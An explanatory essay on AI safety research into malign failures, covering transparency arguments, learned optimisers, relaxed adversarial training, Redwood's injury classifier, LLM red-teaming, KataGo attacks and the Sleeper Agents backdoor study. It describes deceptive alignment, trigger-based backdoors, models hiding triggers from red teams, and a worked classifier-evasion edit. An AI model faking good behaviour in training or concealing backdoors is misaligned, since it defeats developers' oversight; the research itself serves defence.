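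Only one of the competition's benchmarks is built from sentences, and it shows how far these methods are from a guarantee about a chatbot. Its small classifiers detect, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reword a sentence in many ways and use a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then draw the smallest box around those lists, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. Each classifier has about 4,000 parameters, while gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model, has about 20 billion. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a user's wording lands outside the box.

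## 2018 to 2020: Transparency, and training on descriptions of bad inputs

The remaining method on Christiano's February 2018 list was transparency. An engineer who could follow a model's reasoning might predict when it would fail malignly without having the dangerous input or a formal definition of catastrophe.

Christiano illustrated this with a story he admitted was exotic, in which human evolution was part of an alien project to train a mathematician. The aliens take some humans out of their simulation, train them on alien mathematics problems, and over several generations remove everyone who doesn't solve them. If the aliens can test only behaviour, they may conclude that these humans will faithfully solve any problem. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that they work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw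 a chance to escape.

### Why a malign failure should leave traces in training

Looking inside a large network is hard, and a developer can't do it for every possible input. Christiano argued that for malign failures this might not be necessary:

1. A malign failure takes intelligence, because the system has to act competently towards the wrong goal.
2. Gradient descent is the only process that makes the model intelligent, and it adjusts the model only according to what the model does on training inputs.
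3. A part of the model that never does anything on those inputs therefore can't have become intelligent.
4. So the machinery behind a malign failure must also run during training, under conditions in which it does no harm.

Engineers could then look for that machinery while the model processes its actual training data.

The third step is easiest to see with a single ReLU. Suppose it outputs zero on every training input. Slightly changing its weights doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values. An unfamiliar input may activate this ReLU during deployment, but it will contribute only noise, which tends to cause benign failures. The argument doesn't help find benign failures. It also doesn't cover models that weren't produced by gradient descent, since a programmer could write a competent routine by hand and leave it idle until a certain date.

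Rohin Shah thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems would not generalise well beyond their training data. Shah had some sympathy for that assumption but wasn't confident in it, especially for systems with general intelligence. Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on it. A planner that developed on ordinary tasks may plan very well in a situation nobody foresaw, and a malign failure depends on that. He claimed only that the planner must have done something during training. Shah accepted the correction and traced his misreading to one sentence, which he had taken to mean that a model cannot behave intelligently outside its training distribution.

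### A rare condition that redirects ordinary abilities

The argument's weak point is that a malign failure needs very little machinery of its own. For example, an assistant that negotiates with a company's suppliers constantly uses its abilities to plan, persuade and predict what people want. One rare kind of message, such as news that the company's owner has died, could redirect those abilities to moving the company's money elsewhere. The abilities would have run in training, as the argument requires, but they would have looked the same as in any honest negotiation. An engineer would have to find the switch that redirects them, which doesn't have to be intelligent and could be a single comparison.

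Christiano thought that a model that would fail under some condition must, in some sense, be testing for that condition during training. In this example, the assistant would check each message for news of a death and never find any. An engineer could look for that check, but it may be a single inactive unit among millions. Gradient descent would also not directly favor a mechanism that never activates, since it doesn't improve performance in training. The mechanism would have to arise by accident, as a by-product of something useful, or from the model's own reasoning when it first encounters the condition.

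In the last case there may be nothing to find beforehand. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, describes a model that isn't deceptive but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Someone inspecting it during training would correctly find no malign plan. To rule out one forming later, they would have to understand what the model would conclude in circumstances that haven't occurred.

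So the argument narrows the search but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Engineers can ignore parts of a network that never run and study the abilities that a malign failure would use, but they still have to work out what would redirect those abilities. Christiano warned that the discussion was extremely subtle and that it was easy to go wrong without more precision.

He also thought early transparency work, which studied models doing tasks people could do themselves, might stay relevant as AI improved, if amplification kept the overseer ahead of the model.

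### Training away the failures that people can see

Once engineers understand a failure, they can create suitable data and train on it, as in adversarial training. Christiano warned that this puts much more stress on the transparency methods. After many rounds of selection, the only failures left may be ones that engineers can't understand.

Suppose that 10% of the models a training process produces would fail malignly. A transparency tool detects nine tenths of these models, never detects the rest, and raises no false alarms. If developers discard each flagged model and train a new one until a model passes, the model they keep has about a 1.1% chance of failing malignly. If they instead adjust each flagged model until the tool stops flagging it, and half of these adjustments hide the failure without removing it, the chance is 5.5%. Either way, the tool can't detect any failure that remains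 in the final model.

Christiano recommended training on such findings only if developers had a great deal of faith in their methods. He said that developers who felt at all unsure should treat a single potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. The example supports this advice, because a flagged failure shows that the training process can produce malign models, which makes it more likely that the process also produces some that the tool would miss.

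The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later described a more ambitious version of the same plan. Its researchers hoped to describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains, flag signs of deception and of earning reward in unintended ways, and train against those signs. Christiano's warning applies to this plan too, unless the descriptions are complete enough that a model cannot hide a failure.

### Learned optimisers

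Christiano had argued about where to look for a malign failure, but hadn't explained in detail why ordinary training would produce one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed a mechanism. It defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that give a low loss. If it finds a network that itself searches through plans, there are two optimisers, and their objectives may differ. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser, though "learned optimiser" is a plainer name.

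Their example was an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same rewards. If the doors are blue after training and the maze contains red objects, the second agent's ability to navigate still generalises, but it pursues the wrong objective and goes to a red object instead of a door.

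The red-seeking agent also shows a limit of studying a model only on its training data. Its objective is active in every training maze, as Christiano's argument predicts. But redness and doors always occur together in those mazes, so an engineer who only recorded which internal units responded to doors could not tell whether the agent was seeking doors or red things. The engineer would have to separate the two features, perhaps by painting a door blue or altering the network's internal signal for red.

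Why would training produce a network that searches at all? Hubinger and colleagues offered a simple model. Suppose the world contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Let P be the total optimisation that training can perform, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Let x be the amount of searching that the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the amount of optimisation that training needs to build a network capable of it. Training must spread what is left over all N situations, while the network can direct its whole search at the situation in front of it. The total for each situation is

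(P − f(x))/N + x

Training favours the x that makes this largest, and a learned optimiser helps more when the world is more varied. Suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, which adds almost nothing to a total of about 5,000. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, which raises the total from 100 to 125. With 1,000 kinds, it is best to use all of P to build the search, which raises the total from 10 to 100.

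A preference for simple solutions can have the same effect. For a long enough maze, a general maze-solving program is shorter than a list of every turn, so training that favours short programs might produce the general solver even if the training data contains only one maze. Restricting a system to narrow tasks, or penalising it for long computations, should make learned optimisers less likely.

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimiser understands the training objective and pursues it as a means to some other end. They were describing the treacherous turn again, but they also explained how gradient descent could produce a system capable of one.

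All of this was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that their simple model made many questionable assumptions, that the conditions that produce learned optimisers were very poorly understood, and that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous ones. They also said it would be hard to check whether a given network was an optimiser, because the term had no precise general definition and people could not interpret networks well enough. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still describes the risk that a system aware of its situation will fake good behaviour in training to avoid further changes to its goals, though repeating the concern adds no evidence that training produces such systems.

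### Acceptable behaviour

In a 2019 essay on worst-case guarantees, Christiano revised his account of what an adversary should look for. He wanted a notion of "acceptable" behaviour that met two conditions, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* took as its starting point:

- if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, people can be content with it;
- requiring a model always to behave acceptably doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

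Meeting one of these conditions tends to make the other harder to meet. For the negotiating assistant, "never writes more than a thousand words" is easy to satisfy but wouldn't stop it from stealing. "Never agrees to a bad price" would make the problem far harder, since even an excellent negotiator sometimes misjudges a price. "Never deceives the company" might meet both conditions, because it allows the assistant to make honest mistakes or do nothing of interest. Hubinger's other candidates were corrigibility and myopia, which roughly means caring only about the immediate task, not later consequences.

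Developers could add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the loss. Hubinger expected any safe system to do something like this, but it gives no worst-case guarantee, and a deceptive model would behave acceptably during training. The remaining option is adversarial training, but no adversary can construct some of the relevant inputs, such as the hash collision.

### Describing an input without constructing it

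Christiano's answer was to let the adversary submit a pseudo-input, a description of a situation. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "an input that contains a hash collision." He again set two conditions. It must remain easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every allowed description, and the adversary must be able to easily find a description on which the model would behave unacceptably, if one exists.

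The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which describes a failure by definition, so no model could pass, however safe. Such a description gives the adversary too much freedom, much as loose bounds do in verification.

In Christiano's version, an amplified overseer does two jobs. It names a description on which the model is especially likely to act unacceptably, and then judges whether the model really is unacceptable on that description. The model receives a penalty if the answer is yes. Hubinger replaced the yes or no with a probability. If α stands for the description, and both probabilities refer to inputs in actual use, then

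penalty = P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α)

This product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour. It can't exceed the model's total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that total if the description covers every input on which the model misbehaves. The adversary looks for the description that makes the product largest.

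With this penalty, developers no longer have to ban unfair descriptions. For a safe model, the second factor is still 1 for "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", but the first factor is close to zero because such inputs almost never occur.

### A code that anyone can check and nobody can compute

Christiano's example was a model that behaves well until its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has published these factors, but somebody may well do so one day, and they could then appear in the model's input.

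Suppose a model follows this rule, and let the probabilities refer to its whole period of use. The numbers here are only for illustration.

1. The adversary proposes the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". It doesn't need to know them.
2. The overseer estimates a 1% chance that such an input will occur in use.
3. The overseer examines the model and finds that it multiplies pairs of numbers in its input, compares the result with RSA-2048, and changes its goal if they match. It puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour, given the factors, at 95%.
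4. The penalty is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

If training really removes the rule, the overseer's estimate in step 3 might fall to one in 100,000 and the penalty to one in ten million.

Other triggers work in the same way. A model could wait for the year 2030, since dates in its training text reveal roughly when it was trained. It could also wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture. In that case the adversary can't show that a triggering input exists, but the overseer needs only a probability. To define probabilities about mathematical facts, Hubinger suggested asking for the fair price of a bet that pays one dollar if the model misbehaves and returns the stake if the described situation never arises.

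### Why the method depends on transparency

In step 3, nobody has the input, so the overseer can't run the model on it and has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. (Latent adversarial training, a later method, tries to provoke the behaviour by disturbing those internals directly.) Hubinger's probabilities make the adversary's job easier mainly by giving the overseer more to do. If the description is "any input at all", the adversary does no work, the first factor is 1, and the overseer alone has to estimate the model's total probability of misbehaving.

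The overseer also consists partly of copies of the model it is judging, so if the model is deceptive, the copies may be too. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests keeping people involved and using an older version of the model, from before it could deceive, to judge newer ones. If a problem appears, the overseer can look for the saved version in which it began and retrain from just before that point. If the problem persists once it appears, the overseer could search 1,024 versions with about ten checks by testing the middle version and halving the range each time.

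Even with a trustworthy overseer, it is easier to reject a bad model than to approve a good one. Hubinger wanted the overseer to be uncertain by default and to stay uncertain about any part of a model that it couldn't understand. An unacceptable model then fails unless the overseer becomes confident that it is safe, so the adversary only needs to point to a plausible danger that the overseer can't rule out. But an acceptable model also fails if the overseer can't understand it. The method therefore works only if training can find a model that is capable, acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident in it. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition, and thought the approach had little chance if no transparency method could give the overseer that confidence.

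He saw three ways to get one. Engineers could inspect finished models, reward models for being easy to inspect, or design networks whose structure separates their functions. If a network kept its knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its objective in separate places, an overseer could check the objective directly and would only need to confirm that the other two parts favoured no particular goal. Alternatively, developers might train a model that only predicts the world and has no objective, and let people use its knowledge to make decisions.

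A more modest option would use transparency only to learn what the model believes about the differences between training and use. Developers would then run the model only where it couldn't tell the two apart. A deceptive model could still misbehave at random, hoping that it was in use at the time. Suppose it gains only by behaving well through n steps of training and then misbehaving at least once in m steps of use. If it chooses the best fixed rate of misbehaviour and isn't caught in training, its chance of misbehaving in use is m/(m + n). With a million steps of training and 10,000 of use, that is about 1%. With 100 million steps of use, it is about 99%. If a disaster required two separate acts, the 1% would fall to roughly one in 10,000, so limiting the harm any single act can do would help a great deal.

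### What critics doubted

One reader of Hubinger's post thought the penalty could backfire. A model trained to satisfy the overseer's test of acceptability might only appear to satisfy it, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Christiano gave a similar warning about transparency. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the test has to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, the model isn't trying to fool the overseer, and developers face the more ordinary problem of overfitting to the test. He hoped to solve that by training for a condition that was easy to verify and ruled out deception, such as myopia. His reply depends on catching every model early enough, and nobody knew how early that would be.

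Shah welcomed more work on transparency and adversarial training, but was somewhat sceptical of plans that divide a model into knowledge, search and objective. He guessed that a system could think intelligently in many ways that don't separate so neatly. Another reader questioned whether a model that only predicts could work without search. For example, to predict Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new phone, a very accurate model might have to search for solutions to the engineering problems that Apple's staff had faced. Someone replied that such a model might search and still have no aims in the world, but an overseer would then have to verify that it has no aims, which is harder than verifying that it doesn't search.

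Shah also thought developers probably couldn't show that their transparency tools would reveal every possible failure in a form that people understood. This is a serious objection to relaxed adversarial training, because the overseer should approve a model only when it is confident that it would have noticed a problem. Hubinger himself thought that reading a model's knowledge of the world well enough would probably take major advances.

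## 2021 to 2022: The Redwood Research experiment on injuries in fiction

Relaxed adversarial training needed transparency methods that nobody had, but researchers could already try ordinary adversarial training on a language model. Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, began doing so in August 2021. Christiano, who sat on Redwood's board, had proposed the project. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues published the results a year later in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022).

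The task was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any of the characters. An injury stood in for a catastrophe, and Redwood hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, whatever story it received.

### Why injuries

Most people can recognise an injury in a story, but nobody can write a formula that does so, so the experiment needed human judges, like the oracle in Christiano's 2016 model. Ziegler told Filan that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than developers could consult a real overseer. The adversaries could also write any text they liked.

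The instructions were to read the text in the most natural way. A completion counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted.

Christiano made the case for the project before there were any results. He argued that spotting an obvious injury should be easy for a model that understands stories, but that ordinary training leaves it prone to errors on rare inputs. He thought the same would be true of avoiding a real catastrophe. Since most inputs are plainly safe, a filter can tolerate many false alarms, and his target for this one was reliability far beyond 99.99%.

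He also wanted people to practice trying to make models cause harm. In his ideal world, every leading AI company would have a large department doing this, and he thought the work would go much better if the staff had years of experience before the models became dangerous. He acknowledged that Redwood's model would make ordinary mistakes rather than wait for a chance to cause harm, but he guessed that this made the project less useful by a factor of about two, not a hundred.

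### A generator and a filter

The system combined two models. The generator, GPT-Neo, had 2.7 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained it further on fan fiction. The classifier, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, estimated whether a sentence introduced an injury. They worked together as follows:

1. The generator reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth.
2. The classifier gives the proposal a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier injuries.
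3. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the proposal and the generator tries again.
4. The system outputs the first proposal that passes, or nothing if 100 in a row fail.

Redwood trained only the classifier to resist attacks. Contractors labelled 166,210 snippets to train its first version, and each snippet consisted of three sentences and a completion. Injuries are rare even in fan fiction, so the researchers searched for passages likely to contain them, such as those that used "sliced" near a mention of a sword but not near a mention of bread. Redwood trained the classifier to treat a snippet as injurious if the contractor was unsure about it.

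A lower threshold makes the system safer but discards more good completions. To measure the loss of quality, contractors chose the better completion from each pair, with a tie counting as half a win for each. If filtering did not affect quality, filtered completions would win 50% of the time against unfiltered ones. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this win rate stayed above 48%.

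The resulting thresholds were about 0.002, so the system discarded any completion to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless completions. Yet in a new test on 5,000 prompts, filtered completions won 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons, depending on the version of the classifier.

Christiano had hoped for this kind of wide safety margin, and here it barely reduced the quality of the writing. But a story can continue in many equally good ways, so discarding some does little harm. Filan contrasted this with Go, where only a narrow range of moves leads to a win, and Ziegler expected the same caution to reduce performance more in such tasks.

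### Three ways of finding failures

The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and collected the following labels for training.

| Source | Labelled snippets | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Unaided contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors using the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote stories and completions from scratch and watched the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it described an injury and the score was below 0.05. Other people then labelled it, and often disagreed.

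In the second round, GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, generating five to ten for each snippet, and people labelled those. Checking a snippet is much quicker than inventing one, so this round produced the most data, although most of the paraphrases were harmless.

For the third round, Redwood built a tool to help contractors rewrite injurious snippets so that they were still injurious but the classifier no longer flagged them. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. It found these words by computing how strongly the score responded to a small change in the classifier's internal representation of each word. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from another language model, starting with those that lowered the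 score most.

Ziegler and colleagues recorded one such attack. The original completion mentioned a search through "over a hundred bodies", and the classifier scored it at 0.67. The attacker accepted several suggestions, swapping "binoculars" for "rifle" and eventually changing the bodies to "mummified rotting bodies". Some of the attacker's own edits to keep the text coherent raised the score again, but more suggestions brought it back down. After 23 minutes, the score was 0.002.

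After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. They also retrained once partway through the first and third rounds, so that contractors would have a stronger classifier to attack. For the final comparison, they trained four classifiers, the first on ordinary stories alone and each of the others with one more source of adversarial snippets than the one before. They removed an ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, which kept every training set at 166,210 snippets, so any difference between the classifiers would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

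They also tried using a language model as the adversary, which was closer to the game between two learners that Christiano had described in 2016. They rewarded it for text on which two classifiers disagreed. The text had little variety, and the disagreement often came from a false alarm instead of a missed injury. They also suspected a more basic obstacle. If an adversary can reliably identify injurious sentences that the classifier misses, developers should use the adversary as the classifier. Filan objected that an adversary could still propose doubtful cases for people to label, which would add new information. Ziegler agreed and said the original argument had been a little overstated.

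### Failure rates on ordinary stories

The researchers tested the four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 involved an injury. The classifier without adversarial training and the final classifier each missed two of these. Both snippets that the final classifier missed referred to the injury indirectly, for example through a remark that a character had not looked so good last time.

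These counts don't directly give the failure rate of the whole system. If the classifier rejects 95% of the generator's proposals for a violent scene, the system goes through 20 proposals on average before accepting one, and the classifier could miss an injury in any of them. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving such scenes more weight. They estimated that the filtered system would produce an injury about 3 times in 100,000 before adversarial training and 2.2 times afterwards. The 95% intervals ran from 0 to 7 and from 0 to 5.6, and the researchers thought even these understated the uncertainty.

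Without a filter, about 2,400 completions in 100,000 contained an injury. Filtering with a strict threshold reduced failures roughly a thousandfold. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the failure rate on ordinary stories. Ziegler told Filan that this was a little disappointing but, in hindsight, not surprising, because adversarial examples look very different from ordinary ones.

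### The time needed to find a failure

Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to attack. The researchers assigned contractors to classifiers without telling them which one they faced, required them to get below the strict threshold, and had other contractors confirm that each successful snippet was injurious. The average times per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

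| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

According to the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the conference where Ziegler and colleagues published the work, the time without the tool tripled. According to both the conference version and the latest version of the paper, it roughly doubled, from 20 to 44 minutes. The tripling is probably left over from an earlier estimate, because Redwood ran the direct comparison only after first releasing the paper. In that small comparison, the time rose by a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5, so a tripling can't be ruled out.

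Christiano had asked that a red team be better at finding failures than real-world use would be at revealing them, and Redwood's easily met that standard. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random completions would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of that saving came from searching deliberately, since contractors without the tool needed only seven minutes more to find a failure.

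Training also seemed to fix weaknesses without creating many new ones. The final classifier caught most of the attacks designed against earlier versions, and the attacks it missed usually fooled those versions too.

### What a doubling is worth

Someone could still easily break the final classifier in an afternoon. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would find about 37 failures in the original classifier and 18 in the final one. The search time would have to double about 12 more times before finding a single failure took a working year of 2,000 hours.

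The times also depend on what counted as a failure. Many of the successful attacks were borderline, partly because the labels used in the final tests lacked an "unsure" option due to a misunderstanding. The worst of ten snippets that beat the original classifier mentioned that a character had lost a hand. In the worst of ten that beat the final classifier, a girl in the afterlife sees her father, which implies that he has died. This suggests that the remaining failures had become milder, but the only evidence is one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

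Members of the team could still find much clearer failures. After about an hour with the tool, one of them got a classifier to miss a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, followed by a string of irrelevant phrases about camouflaged ships and espionage. After publication, a colleague found a similar example in about 40 minutes, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

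One reader of Redwood's announcement argued that techniques with this result had not substantially increased robustness. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that an unassisted person could not find a failure and even someone with transparency tools would find it very hard. Doublings can add up, but he guessed that the first one took much less effort than later ones would.

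In its reply, the team conceded that it had hoped for more. It blamed the small scale of the experiment, since 4,900 labels from the tool were few for a model with 304 million parameters, and it expected larger models to learn more from each example. Larger models also cost more to train, so spending more on adversarial training would add proportionally less to the total. Nate Thomas, another of the researchers, later told a different critic that the classifier had seemed substantially more robust than a sentiment classifier that Meta had trained in a similar way. This impression came from trying Meta's model, and the difference was not measured.

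A follow-up analysis supports the first part of the reply. The final classifier had barely learned from the tool-assisted attacks. It gave more than 99% of a held-out set of them a score below 0.5, although people had labelled about two thirds of that set injurious. It could catch many of them only with the strict threshold. The experiment therefore can't show how well adversarial training works when a model does learn from its training examples.

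This explains the small gain, but it doesn't show that a larger model would do much better. The paper predicted that larger models would perform substantially better but still leave developers in much the same position, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand. Later attempts to train far larger language models against attack are a better test of the reply.

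### Redwood's own reassessment

In September 2022, Ziegler published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, calling the tone of the original announcement too positive and expressing regret for giving a misleading impression. Redwood had hoped to build the first deep learning system that avoided a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability, but had fallen well short. Ziegler didn't consider the outcome a convincing negative result either, because poor choices in the training process could explain it.

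One such choice was to ask contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, which led them to write borderline cases. The classifier then had few blatant failures to learn from, so it isn't surprising that blatant failures survived. Ziegler thought Redwood should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injuries they could get past the classifier.

Redwood had also retrained the classifier too rarely. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. More frequent retraining would have stopped these tricks from working, forcing contractors to explore other kinds of text and eventually to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs that text had been written with the tool, without becoming more robust to anything else, in which case even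 the doubling overstates the improvement.

Ziegler's most important criticism was of the task. A classifier can miss an injury because it lacks the ability to recognize it, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A much larger model would have made fewer of these mistakes, but that would have taught researchers little about alignment. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about malign failures in either direction. Christiano had foreseen this limitation, but the results suggest that it mattered more than his factor of two allowed.

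Ziegler wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that only a competent system can cause. For example, Redwood could have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the generator itself to avoid them. A weak model would then almost never fail, and a model able to describe an injury vividly should understand injuries well enough to learn to avoid describing them. He also told Filan that researchers should define the true catastrophe narrowly for testing but train the system to avoid a wider set of outcomes, which would leave a margin for error. Redwood had used the same broad definition for both training and testing, so its classifier had no such margin.

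Making these changes would have meant starting almost from scratch. Redwood instead turned to simpler tasks in which a program can check for the catastrophe, so researchers could test attacks and training methods without waiting for contractors.

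## 2022 to 2026: Adversarial training of language models

Even with Redwood's tool, a contractor took 13 minutes on average to find one failure in the original classifier. A language model can write thousands of test questions in that time, and since 2022 developers have increasingly used language models to generate attacks.

### Language models as adversaries

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher wrote the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive answers. In the simplest attack, Gopher continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone, producing half a million different questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer.

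The researchers then tried to raise that rate. One method showed the adversary some questions that had already worked, and another trained it on them. The most aggressive method used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the adversary whenever the chatbot gave an offensive answer. More than 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. Redwood's language-model adversary had also produced text with little variety. This is a problem for adversarial training because a model trained on thousands of versions of one question may learn little about any other. Penalizing the adversary more heavily for drifting from its original way of writing made its questions more varied but less successful.

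The classifier serves as Christiano's oracle, so the search misses any failure the classifier misses. The search also covers only the kinds of questions that the adversary tends to write. If half a million questions had produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 6 in a million, but only for questions from that adversary. Human adversaries write different questions, and 36% of those in a set written by paid people were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated adversary. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using automated attacks to complement human ones.

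Adversarial training puts such attacks in a loop. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a typical version:

1. Attack the current model and add 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from ordinary data.
3. Train the model on them, then attack the new version.

Here the attacks always target the latest model, whereas Redwood had retrained its classifier only occasionally. The pool keeps older attacks in the training data.

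### Whether larger models are more robust

Redwood had blamed its modest result partly on scale and expected larger models to learn more from each example. Howe and colleagues tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising spam. Their main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of a text.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. In judging film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise reports that size alone does not consistently make language models more robust.

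Increasing a model's size seems to improve its resistance to attacks more when the model has had safety training. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, the larger ones were harder to attack. The other types of model showed no trend with size.

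On several tasks in Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, as Redwood had predicted, but they needed more compute in total because each example took more to process.

The protection carried over to some new attacks. Large models trained against meaningless text added to the end of a prompt kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the text nine tenths of the way through. No model was reliably robust when the attacker put it at the beginning, though a person would ignore such text wherever it appeared.

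To find out whether attackers or defenders gain more when both use more compute, Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time as the defender did more adversarial training. For every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than double its own to maintain that success rate. For illustration, if the compute the attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender that used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

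Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more resources than defending, though none of the models in the study had reached that point. Even then, attacks would still be possible for anyone with enough resources. A 2% success rate means that one attack in fifty succeeds, which is far too many when a single success could be catastrophic.

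### Go programs after adversarial training

Go should be a favourable case for adversarial training because an attacker can only make legal moves and the game's result shows whether an attack succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to defend KataGo, which had lost to an adversary from FAR.AI that exploited its inaccurate evaluation of groups of stones that form a ring. Human players can easily learn to avoid the trap.

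KataGo's developers had already begun adversarial training. They started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed the ring attack, and KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it. One of them used an unrelated trick to win 91% of its games, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo. Another used the ring attack with a larger ring and won 56% of its games against an even newer version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched about a thousand times as much per move as superhuman play requires.

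For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's compute, won 42% of its games at the same very deep level of search. Another adversary, not used in those rounds, won 81% at a shallower level, with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, but the ring attack also beat this version.

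The program evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which the program practises against an opponent with the same blind spots. Its success against past attacks was a poor predictor of its success against the next one. Like KataGo's earlier losses, these were benign failures, so they are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to remove a wrong goal.

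### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Backdoors let researchers study something closer to a malign failure, because the model can behave perfectly until the trigger appears. Researchers can also plant a backdoor deliberately, so they know for certain whether training has removed it.

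In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained language models to behave normally most of the time but harmfully when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a sign that the year was 2024. They then applied ordinary safety training, using supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could persist through all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

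A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network scores each prompt on how strongly it suggests that the year is 2024, and misbehaves when the score is above 0.5. A red team that doesn't know the trigger finds an odd prompt that scores 0.6, and the developers train the network to behave well on it. The network could lose the harmful behaviour altogether, or it could just raise its threshold to 0.7. Either change removes the failure the red team found, but with the higher threshold, a real trigger that scores 0.95 still works and the backdoor is harder for the red team to set off by accident. Christiano's staged mutinies have the same weakness if a system can learn to tell them from real ones.

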